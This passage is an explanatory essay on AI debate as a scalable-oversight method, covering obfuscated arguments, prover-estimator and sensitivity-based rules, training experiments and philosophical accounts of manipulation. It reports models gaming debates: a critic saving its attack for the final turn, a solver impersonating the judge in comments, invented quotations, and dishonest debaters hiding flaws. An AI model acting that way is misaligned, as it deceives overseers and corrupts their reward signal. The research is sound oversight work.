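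The debate follows a single path, so Alice writes only two claims at each of ten levels, or 20 in total, instead of all 1,024 leaves. Bob has to guess at each level which of the two is false. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he can do "no better than random guessing", so on average he will reach the false leaf in only one debate out of 1,024. Following a single path lets a judge settle a long argument quickly, but it also lets Alice defend one that she has never worked out.

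A real judge would probably find the logical version odd, because A could be any statement with a 50% chance of being true. If A were "the east bank's owner was born on an even-numbered day", the judge would ask what that had to do with the barrier. The recipe for ordinary debates therefore requires related claims that an honest debater might make.

### A number with secret factors

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Computers can quickly test whether a number of this size is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

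Two debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that reports that RSA-2048 isn't prime, then proves that the test is always right when it gives this result. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that the two claims seem about equally likely to be wrong.

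The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range and find the smaller factor after about a thousand steps. But the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about his proof. She can say that one of its steps must be wrong, because her own argument shows that the number is prime, but that she doesn't know which.

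*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which Alice divides all the numbers up to the one in question into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. When Bob disputes an interval, she divides it again, and he can only keep guessing where a factor might be. The paper also proposes new debate rules to deal with the problem.

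Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in his proof would be much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Suppose an able opponent would find a mistake in a flawed proof 90% of the time. If the opponent finds nothing, the odds that the proof is sound go up by a factor of ten. But if the honest debater fails to find a factor, the judge learns almost nothing, because he would have failed anyway.

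A reader of *Debate update* asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. For a proof this short, the judge probably could, which is another reason the example is easier than a real case.

### What the judge sees

In a physics debate, the judge sees a long, complicated argument. One debater says a flaw is so unlikely that the judge should trust the argument, and the other says there is probably a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge inspects will be correct if the argument is honest, but nearly every step will also be correct if it is obfuscated. Finding no error in 50 of an argument's 1,024 leaves should therefore barely change the judge's confidence, just as ten clean checks of a long calculation should barely change the councillor's.

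Barnes and Christiano looked for features that distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are usually long and conjunctive, meaning that they fail if any step is wrong, but honest arguments can be too. One honest argument about physics had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. An obfuscated argument also doesn't reflect how its author reached her answer, but neither does an honest expert's argument when she relied on intuition and has to spell everything out for a layperson.

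Asking the debaters for probabilities doesn't help much either. In one honest argument, the largest disagreement about any leaf claim was roughly 100% versus 96%. If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being right, there is only a 29% chance that all of them are, so the dishonest debater can reject the conclusion while raising only small doubts about each claim.

A judge who knows little physics will find it hard to decide between two such high probabilities. Barnes and Christiano scored debaters by how much probability they gave to the right answer. Suppose the honest debater gives the step a 99.9% chance of being correct and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under standard logarithmic scoring, the honest debater gets the higher expected score only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure that the step is correct. In Barnes and Christiano's own debates, judges often needed to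 be at least 99% confident, which the two researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

The judge could instead follow a fixed rule whenever neither debater can point to a flaw. A rule of accepting the argument will let dishonest debaters win with obfuscated ones, while a rule of rejecting it will make honest debaters lose whenever the right answer needs a long argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Even a draw defeats the purpose of debate, because a system that gets the same reward for honest and dishonest arguments won't learn to prefer honest ones.

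### Arguments small or robust enough to trust

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust, meaning that it is correct unless it has many flaws. A list of 100 separate benefits is robust, so a few random checks can test it even if neither debater knows where the flaws are.

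They had originally hoped for much more. They had used cross-examination to extend the theoretical result from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. But both results assumed debaters with unlimited computation. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA.

MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Arthur may choose at random what to check and may have a small chance of error. Many complexity theorists suspect that MA is no larger than NP, the class that a judge could already handle with one AI system. If so, the second debater adds much less than the original theory predicted.

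Barnes and Christiano point out that a team that can check that many steps doesn't need a complicated debate. Both debaters can write out their whole arguments, and a program trained to imitate a human judge can look for flaws. The program could check arguments much longer than any person could read, but not arbitrarily long ones. An argument of the kind Alice builds would have more than a billion leaves at depth 30, and checking them at one per second would take 34 years.

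This is a serious restriction because experts know many things that they can't quickly prove to a layperson. An experienced hydrologist might be justifiably 90% sure that a consultant's estimate of a river's flow is too high. To prove it to a layperson, she would have to justify every concept she used, and the argument might run to thousands of steps. Her experience may also be little help in finding the flaw in the consultant's calculation if the calculation divides the problem in a way she never would.

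Iterated amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano, may face a parallel problem. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In amplification, a person divides a hard question into easier ones, an AI model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which prepares it for harder questions, and the process repeats. Barnes explained to Filan that each round teaches the model to imitate a larger tree of questions and answers.

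In amplification, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a set of smaller questions that includes some the model can't answer. For example, someone might ask whether RSA-2048 has prime factors and split this into a thousand questions, one for each range of numbers. If the model answers "no" every time, it will be right at least 998 times, but the combined answer will be wrong. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In a reply to a comment, Barnes and Christiano said that a trainer can't always tell such a set of questions from a good one without unpacking all of it.

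### Ways out suggested by readers

One reader of *Debate update* proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step. This would help in the RSA-2048 case, where the honest debater can explain why the flaw is so hard to find. But a physicist may only be able to say that she has solved many problems and that this way of dividing one up feels messy.

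The judge can't check a feeling, but could give it some weight if the physicist's hunches had usually been right. This doesn't work in AI debate, because both debaters are copies of the same system and have the same track record. The dishonest copy can also claim that the honest copy's argument feels messy.

Barnes and Christiano think debate is better suited to knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge gained by noticing patterns. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked on all its training data. To check in a debate that the rule worked, somebody would have to go back through the data.

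Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate, in language the judge understands. Each could then quote the other's text and point out contradictions or unsupported statements. The authors replied that this works and is close to how they would expect to run debates in practice. But it is limited to arguments short enough to write down, which means problems in MA. It does make obfuscation more work, because Alice would have to produce all 1,024 leaves instead of 20 claims, but somebody would still have to check them.

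Obfuscated arguments could also arise outside physics, because they require only relevant claims that neither debater can settle, and most subjects have plenty of those. Mathematicians, for example, have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. The physics puzzles were probably harder to debate than most questions, though, because Barnes and colleagues had deliberately looked for ones that had no simple, conclusive answer and required people to combine several strands of reasoning. Obfuscation may matter less in history or law, where a conclusion often rests on several independent pieces of evidence and can survive the loss of one.

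Another commenter doubted that most bad arguments work this way. The commenter said that people who disagree about religion or politics start from different assumptions and would never agree on whether each step was valid. This may well explain many human quarrels, but two copies of one AI system share most of their assumptions. They can agree that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake.

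It isn't clear how hard the flaws in the physics arguments are to find. In a problem about a ball attached to a pole, a commenter noticed that the honest debater had doubted every component equally, as would someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and the authors replied that they had not tested this systematically but would be excited to see others do it.

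They added that people may not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments, even if AI systems could be. If other physicists found the flaws easily, the 2020 result would look weaker, but an AI system might still hide a flaw well enough that those same physicists would miss it.

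## Debate rules designed to defeat obfuscated arguments

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he can win only by finding its flaw. Researchers have tried making Alice write out her whole argument so that he can find the flaw, and changing the rules so that he can win without finding it.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes that one debater, Alice, write out her complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other debater, Bob, reads all of it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the human judge checks only that step.

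Alice can't base her argument on a claim that nobody can settle, because a person has to be able to judge every step. If her argument is wrong, Bob can check the steps one at a time to find the bad one. In the original theory of AI debate, the honest debater might have needed an exponential amount of computation to win. Under these rules, a polynomial amount is always enough, even if the dishonest debater can do exponentially more.

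Doubly-efficient debate can require very long arguments. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, Alice has to write a million steps and Bob has to read them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that has written a large piece of software. Under the original rules, Bob might say that one function returns a wrong value, Alice might cite the documentation of a library it uses, and Bob might reply that the documentation describes a different version. The judge can look up which version is installed without understanding the rest of the program. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the program works before Bob had disputed any of it.

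### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues went back to splitting claims a few at a time, but gave Bob a different job. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob no longer attacks her claims. He only says how likely each one is to be true, and she has to show that he is mistaken. In the version of July 2026, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. She receives a small opening payment, which is larger the more his probability favours her answer.
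2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into q subclaims. Everyone has already agreed on a rule for combining them, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
4. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split. If it has moved in the direction she predicted, Bob pays her the difference, and if it has moved the other way, she pays him.
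5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. When they reach a claim simple enough for the judge, the judge rules on it. Alice wins or loses the difference between the ruling (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's probability, depending on whether she predicted the direction correctly.

The stakes rise by the same factor, ρ (rho), in each round. If ρ is 4 and Alice splits the claim only once, the opening score is at most 1/16 of a point, the score in step 4 is at most 1/4, and the score from the judge's ruling is at most 1.

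Suppose that a flood barrier really will survive a severe storm. Alice says so, and Bob dishonestly gives it a 10% chance. She says that this is too low and splits the claim into subclaims. If Bob is now honest about the subclaims, his probability that the barrier will survive rises to 100%, and he loses 0.9 × 1/4, or 0.225, points to her.

He could instead stick to 10% by giving false probabilities for the subclaims. Suppose that errors in the subclaims can grow at most fourfold by the conclusion. To be wrong by 0.9 about the barrier, he must then be wrong by at least 0.225 about some subclaim. Alice chooses that subclaim and wins at least 0.225 points when the judge rules on it. His lie reduced his opening loss by only 0.9 × 1/16, or about 0.056 points, so he would have done better to tell the truth.

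If the stakes did not rise, Bob would gain from the lie, because he would save 0.9 points at the start and might lose only 0.225 at the end.

### Why hiding a flaw stops paying

Now suppose the barrier will fail, but Alice claims it will survive. She splits this into ten claims that must all be true for it to survive. One of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the original rules, Bob would have a one in ten chance of attacking the false one.

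As an estimator, he can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the barrier has no chance of surviving. This matches the 0% he gave at the start, so Alice wins nothing in step 4.

She must now choose a claim and say whether his 90% is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, she will win 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, so her average winnings are zero. They are also zero if she says it is too high. She can split the claim she chose into ten more, but Bob will give each of those a 1% chance of being false, and again she won't be able to predict which way he is wrong.

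This works only if Bob gives probabilities for combinations of claims. If he gave each of the ten claims a 90% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all ten hold would be about 35%. His probability for the barrier would then jump from 0% to 35%, and Alice could earn a reward by predicting that change.

To win, Alice now has to show an error in Bob's doubts, and she can do that only if she knows something he doesn't.

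In less simple cases, Bob's errors might follow a pattern, such as being too doubtful about soil. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob exists whose errors Alice can barely exploit. They start with a Bob who gives every combination the same probability, then repeatedly correct any pattern that Alice could use against him, and they show that this takes fairly few corrections. But each correction requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can run this procedure, and developers would have to hope that training finds such a Bob.

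### What the rules guarantee

The first guarantee, completeness, protects an honest Alice. If she answers correctly, knows the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and has a stable way of splitting her claim, her average reward is at least a fixed amount, however much computation Bob uses against her. The second, soundness, limits her reward for wrong answers. Whatever strategy she uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly that fixed amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, and he needs only moderately more computation than she does.

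If d is the number of times Alice splits a claim, the guarantees are:

completeness: E[honest Alice's payoff] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

soundness: E[Alice's payoff] ≤ P(her answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

η is a margin of error, and Bob can halve it by doing about four times as much computation. If η is negligible, an Alice who answers 60% of questions correctly can get at most 60% of the payoff that an honest Alice is guaranteed. Developers can therefore use Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked.

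These amounts are small. If ρ is 4 and Alice splits five times, honesty earns her 1/4,096 of a point per debate, while the final ruling is worth up to one point. Training would need on the order of 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates to get a useful signal. If claims split ten ways and Bob guessed where the flaw was, training would need about 10⁵ (100,000) debates.

Soundness holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a wrong answer to a particular one. Soundness also assumes that Bob has adapted to Alice's strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train Bob several times for each time they train Alice.

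### Stable and delicate arguments

Stability is the assumption that made Bob's lie about the barrier unprofitable. Under this assumption, if no subclaim's probability is off by more than ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ × ε, so a small ρ keeps small errors small.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose there are 60 studies and 40 favour the drug. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Someone could do the most damage with the smallest errors by picking ten of the 40 at random and overturning them. Each of the 40 then has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The error has grown from 25% to 100%, so ρ is 4.

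A conjunctive argument fails if any one of its claims is wrong. If one of q claims, picked at random, is wrong, each claim has a 1/q chance of being wrong and the conclusion is again certain to be wrong, so ρ = q. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that a majority can be nearly as easy to overturn. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a single bad paper among those 50 would overturn the majority.

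| What the conclusion needs | Subclaims that support it | How many must fail to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 60 studies | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Most of 99 papers | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All of 10 claims | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| All of 100 claims | 100 | 1 | 100 |

An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper later, found and corrected the error. The old definition used conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given the truth of others), while the new one uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. These probabilities can differ greatly. For example, when exactly one of ten claims is false, each has a 10% chance of being false, but if the other nine are true, the tenth is certainly false.

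### Why Alice can make only a few claims at a time

Ten subclaims can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and Bob has to give a probability for each. The amount of computation that the proof allows him contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which grows very quickly:

| Subclaims per split (q) | q × 2^(3q) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 5 | 163,840 |
| 10 | about 11 billion |

For 60 studies, the factor would have 56 digits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q is a small constant. This is awkward, because their rules take less work than searching the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than q. If six of nine subclaims support a majority, ρ is 3, a third of q, but the factor is already about 1.2 billion. The factor is an upper limit from a proof, though, and a trained Bob might need far less.

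### Correct arguments that lose

Prover-estimator debate also penalises some correct arguments. Suppose the stakes are set for a ρ of 4, and Alice makes a correct argument with two levels of ten claims, all of which must be true. Against an honest Bob, she would earn 1/64 of a point.

Bob can lie by saying that one of the first ten claims is false, without saying which. When Alice chooses one and splits it, he says there is a 10% chance that one of the next ten is false. His probabilities are consistent, and he is wrong by only 1% about each of the final claims. Alice therefore wins only 0.01 points when the judge rules, and Bob gains by lying. With five levels, the same lie would leave her with about 4% of the points she should have earned.

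Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules provide no way to distinguish correct arguments of this kind from false ones. A false argument loses even if it is unstable, so the rules stay safe but become less useful. The flood report's long chain of calculations would probably fail, no matter how carefully the engineers had done them.

Alice needs only one stable way of making her case. She might replace the chain with records of how similar barriers performed in a few dozen other towns, if such records exist. For mathematics, which rarely offers that kind of choice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the proofs and using debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

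### Testing how sensitive an argument is

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, found simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors in the subclaims, and if it is above an agreed limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with the more important ones more likely to be picked, and the debate continues with that subclaim until the judge can rule on it.

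For example, Alice might say that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her. If the true share is half or less, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support her, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those at random. He needs to understand how her argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which papers she is wrong about.

Over d levels, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is a 1 in 1,024 chance per debate, so about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. This guarantee holds for each individual question, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

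Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if they can use human judgement only by asking the judge questions. For a conjunctive argument that splits each claim into ten at each of five levels, giving 100,000 claims at the bottom, Bob and the judge together would need at least 80,000 checks to get the right answer at least 90% of the time. Better rules would have to use more than the judge's answers, such as knowledge of how people arrive at their judgements, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could get enough of it.

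Barnes and Christiano think a judge can trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would probably find. Consistent with this view, Li and colleagues' rules let Bob reject any other argument before the search begins.

### The one test of prover-estimator debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things developers would need before relying on debate for safety. The 2025 paper expresses optimism that prover-estimator debate would provide one, but calls this "an open question". It was also unclear whether models that learn to debate would produce obfuscated arguments at all.

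In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small versions of Meta's Llama, with one, three and eight billion parameters, to play both roles. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long, and larger commercial models judged the debates. Guan and Hou trained Bob after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth batch.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed during training. In a debate between copies of the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Bob gave them all probabilities near 50%, even though he had access to the passage.

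Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that a model can learn to follow them, and call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. The first point is fair, since the proof shows that a good Bob exists but not that training will produce one. The second is hard to support with such small models. A Bob that can't identify whether a statement about a passage is true would do badly under any rules. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation.

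### Experiments with simpler debates

Other researchers have trained models on debates in which nobody splits claims. Alice proposes a solution to a problem, Bob criticises it, and a judge accepts or rejects the solution.

In *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-30B to debate competition mathematics problems, usually before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they trained two versions of the debater Alice without debate: one on the correct answers and one to convince the judge with no opponent. All the versions of Alice became more accurate. With the weak judge, those trained through debate ended up between the other two in accuracy.

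Bob learned to get correct solutions rejected. In the longer version of the debate, he would first say that a solution appeared correct, then denounce it in his final turn, when Alice could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge was rejecting many more correct solutions. Alice's accuracy kept rising anyway, perhaps because better solutions were still more likely to be accepted. Wells and colleagues ran each version only once, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

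A run of 100 steps, with 512 debates in each, cost about $250, or half a cent per debate. With a ρ of 4, ten levels require about a million debates, which would cost about $5,000 at that price. Searching ten-way splits by guesswork would take ten billion debates and cost about $49 million. Debates with ten levels would cost more than half a cent each, but the ratio between the two totals would be the same.

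In *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a former policy debater responded to an earlier presentation of this work. Policy debate bans new arguments in the closing speeches and gives the last word to the side that has to prove its case. Similar rules would stop Bob from saving his attack for the end, but they wouldn't prevent obfuscation, because the flaw is in Alice's argument from the beginning. The debater also warned that limiting the length of speeches might lead models to invent their own version of spreading and argue in compressed, inhuman language.

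Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a critic can prevent some cheating. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When Alice, the solver, trained without Bob, the critic, she learned to fool the judge (reward hacking). Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or Bob. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell.

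Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob as a critic and stayed near there. It had peaked at 72.6% without him, and training on the correct answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The improvement is modest, but it is useful that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, which they acknowledge may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. In early experiments without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Volume can therefore sway an AI judge as well as a person, although here the effect came from a known bias.

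When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and keeping its answers under 50 words, Bob started inventing quotations from Alice's solutions. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate. In another experiment, they used the correct answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, but he improved only slowly. He could learn to tell good solutions from bad ones but had trouble convincing the judge, so he may lose even when he finds the flaw in an argument.

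Researchers disagree about whether Bob, the critic, needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics helped no more than having no critic. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found no clear advantage in optimising Bob as well as Alice. But they imitated training by having models write several answers and keeping the best, which can only select behaviour that a model already shows fairly often. Real training can teach Alice new tricks, which Bob may then have to learn to answer.

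Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on code and logic problems without training the debaters. A critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. So a Bob who knows that an obfuscated argument is wrong but can't say where might still help the judge by taking a position, provided he also concedes when a solution is right. Kenton and colleagues found that by late in training Bob rarely did, so the judge would learn very little from his position.

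Wells, Kenton and their colleagues describe tricks that the opposing debater can point out, such as inventing a quotation or impersonating the judge, so these are not obfuscated arguments. Solutions to competition problems are also usually short enough for Bob to read every step, which leaves Alice little room to hide a flaw. Guan and Hou propose a proper test, with deep trees of claims, hidden flaws and some branches that are much harder to check than others, but they would wait to run it until the debaters can learn the game.

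## Whether overwhelming volume bypasses rational agency

Researchers evaluate the rules of AI debate by whether they lead a judge to the right answer. A councillor who checks ten claims in a 400-page consultants' report and votes for a good flood barrier has also reached the right answer. But she might still complain that the consultants sent her more claims than anyone could check in an evening instead of reasoning with her.

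Her complaint concerns her rational agency, her capacity to form beliefs and decisions by weighing reasons. Someone bypasses it if he changes her belief by some means other than her weighing of reasons. In 1974, the philosopher Lawrence Stern described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities". Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that this seems to be the most popular account of what sets manipulation apart.

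Cohen illustrates the account with a long list of tactics, such as flattering a man before asking him for something or whispering messages to him as he falls asleep. One of them is to present "an excessive load of (relevant) information", so that he can't assess the details. Cohen doesn't argue for including it, but the argument is easy to supply:

1. Influence respects a listener's rational agency only if it works through her assessment of reasons.
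2. A listener who gets more arguments than she can check doesn't assess most of them.
3. Her belief changes because of the arguments she didn't assess.

If all three are true, the influence bypasses her rational agency, at least in part. The councillor began at 50% and ended at 90%, but her ten checks justified 60%. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to the rise from 60% to 90%.

### Trusting other people's reasons

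The premise about respect is much too strict if it requires a listener to assess the reasons for the conclusion itself. A councillor who defers to a reliable hydrologist doesn't assess the facts about soil or storms, but nobody would say that the hydrologist bypassed the councillor's reason.

A defender of the argument can relax the premise so that the listener must assess either the reasons for the conclusion or the reasons for trusting the speaker. The councillor meets this condition if she looked into the hydrologist's record. The relaxed premise still seems to exclude overload persuasion, because the trust the consultants have earned does not account for the extra 30 points.

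If the councillor is more confident than her assessment supports, she may have reached that confidence by reasoning badly. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill and gets the wrong total has still done arithmetic. To show that the consultants bypassed her reasoning, a defender of that claim must show that her extra confidence didn't come from her reasoning.

### How much assessment is enough

The councillor glances at a table on page 180, sees that it cites a source and that the numbers seem plausible, and turns the page. Most people assess most of what they read this way. If a glance counts as assessment, she assessed the half of the report that she had time to read.

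One reply is that a reader who glances at a report's figures has assessed them only if her reaction depends on whether they are right. If she would have turned the page either way, she learned nothing about their accuracy. This would happen if everything in the report seemed valid. Many of the people who talked to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders may have been in this position, since their sense of being lied to was almost unrelated to how many claims were false.

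This makes assessment a matter of degree, and a glance at the table is probably weaker evidence than even one of her ten checks. The premise that she doesn't assess most of the arguments is nearly true of a typical overloaded listener, but it isn't strictly true of the pages she read.

### What moved her

Taken literally, the third premise is false. The content of pages the councillor never opened can't have changed her mind. She was persuaded by evidence about those pages, such as the report's thickness, its sensible headings and the fact that the ten claims she checked were sound. She noticed all of this and may well have weighed it.

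A reader who can't check every argument can still reason well when she gives weight to their volume. A sample she has checked and found free of errors, or the number of independent arguments, can support a list of separate benefits. In these cases she is responding to reasons for believing that the pages she hasn't read are good. If her inference is fair, she is no more confident than she should be, and the influence isn't overload persuasion.

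The defender can then restate the premise to say that the councillor's extra confidence comes from the bulk of the report, and would have been the same if the unread pages had been worthless. That is true, but the bulk could have raised her confidence in two ways. She may have reasoned badly, for example by thinking that nobody writes 400 pages about a bad idea, or she may not have reasoned at all and simply found the weight of the report reassuring.

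Suppose a firm's 400-page report makes a reader more confident in its recommendation. She may have inferred something from the length, or the length may just have reassured her. Only the reassurance bypasses her reasoning. Now suppose a colleague tells her that the firm sends 400 pages whatever it recommends. If she had inferred something from the length, she now has a reason to become less confident. If she agrees that the length isn't evidence but stays just as sure, her confidence probably wasn't based on a reason.

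The argument shows that part of the listener's confidence doesn't depend on how good most of the arguments she hears are. This might happen because she never engaged her reasoning, or because her reasoning misled her. The argument therefore doesn't show that overload persuasion always bypasses rational agency.

### Subverting instead of bypassing

Stern's phrase also covers subverting a person's rational capacities, which might fit the councillor better. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, tries out several meanings of "bypass" and "subvert". By rational capacities he means, roughly, the abilities to revise beliefs logically, compare options against one's values, adjust to new information and act on the result.

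To bypass a person's rational agency completely, an influencer would have to do something like brainwashing. In an example Gorin takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean who wants a professor called Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her into being industrious. The consultants did nothing like this to the councillor, who spent the evening reading and thinking.

Subverting someone's rational agency could mean putting her in a state where she can't reason properly. In one of Gorin's examples, a person reminds a companion who compulsively checks the stove that it might be on, so that they turn back and miss a play. A 400-page report might have a similar effect if it left the councillor too tired to think. But she would have the same 90 unchecked claims if she had stopped reading while she was still fresh.

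Bypassing rational agency could also mean preventing someone's reasoning from serving her own aims. If the $9 million barrier would save the town only $12 million, the councillor should vote no at 60%, so a report that takes her to 90% makes her act against her own aims. If it would save $30 million, she should vote yes at either figure, so the report does no such harm. On this definition, whether the report bypasses her agency depends on the cost of flood damage, which is odd because she read the same pages and thought the same thoughts in both cases.

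On Gorin's broadest reading, a person's rational capacities are supposed to guide her to whatever there is good reason to do, even if she doesn't see the reason. On this reading, the consultants subvert her capacities if the barrier is a bad idea, but they might not if it is a good one.

Gorin rejects the whole approach because he thinks people can manipulate each other with nothing but good reasons. He imagines planning to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments until then, but he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If she later read about the plot in his journal, Gorin says, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along. If he is right, the consultants can't clear themselves just by showing that every page was accurate.

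A more general problem is that "bypass" is hard to define in a way that fits manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly any ordinary manipulation bypasses reason if the word means leaving a person's deliberation out altogether, as people imagine hypnosis does. If it means letting anything non-rational into her deliberation, too much counts as bypassing reason. Cohen gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing well for a job interview, which are attempts to influence someone without giving reasons but aren't normally called manipulative. On this looser definition, consultants would bypass the councillor's reason just by putting their report in a handsome binding.

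### Two firms and one report

Suppose two consulting firms would each send the councillor the same 400 pages. The thorough firm includes everything because it thinks councillors would want to see it. The crafty firm could make its case in 40 pages, but adds 360 accurate ones because it expects her to give up checking and assume the report is sound.

If manipulation depends only on what happens in the councillor's head, the two firms must be judged alike. Both manipulated her on the loose reading of "bypass", and neither did on the literal reading.

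Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. The encyclopedia quotes Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define it as influencing people in a way they aren't, and couldn't easily become, aware of. The councillor can see the pile of paper and knows that she hasn't read most of it, so the influence isn't hidden in any obvious way. But she may not know how much the pile has impressed her. Radim Belohrad instead requires the manipulator to hide his intentions. By that standard, the crafty firm manipulates her and the thorough one doesn't, because the crafty firm wants her to believe that it wrote 400 pages to inform her when it had another purpose.

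Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares influencing people to adjusting psychological levers. Beliefs, desires and emotions have ideal settings, and a manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from them. Philosophers call this the trickery account because the ideals that count are the manipulator's own. If the thorough firm sincerely thinks that the evidence justifies 90% confidence, it isn't trying to give the councillor a faulty belief, even if it is wrong about the evidence. The crafty firm is manipulating her if it wants her to be 90% confident but thinks that the evidence justifies only 60%.

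Noggle also counts misdirected attention as a fault, so the crafty firm manipulates her if it adds pages to draw her attention away from the awkward one about the next village, even if it sincerely believes in the barrier. The philosopher Claudia Mills defines manipulation more narrowly, as disguising bad reasons as good ones or faulty arguments as sound. Mills would probably not call a firm manipulative if each of its reasons is good. But her definition does cover a debater who uses an obfuscated argument to defend a conclusion she knows is false, since the debater knows the argument is faulty even though she can't say where.

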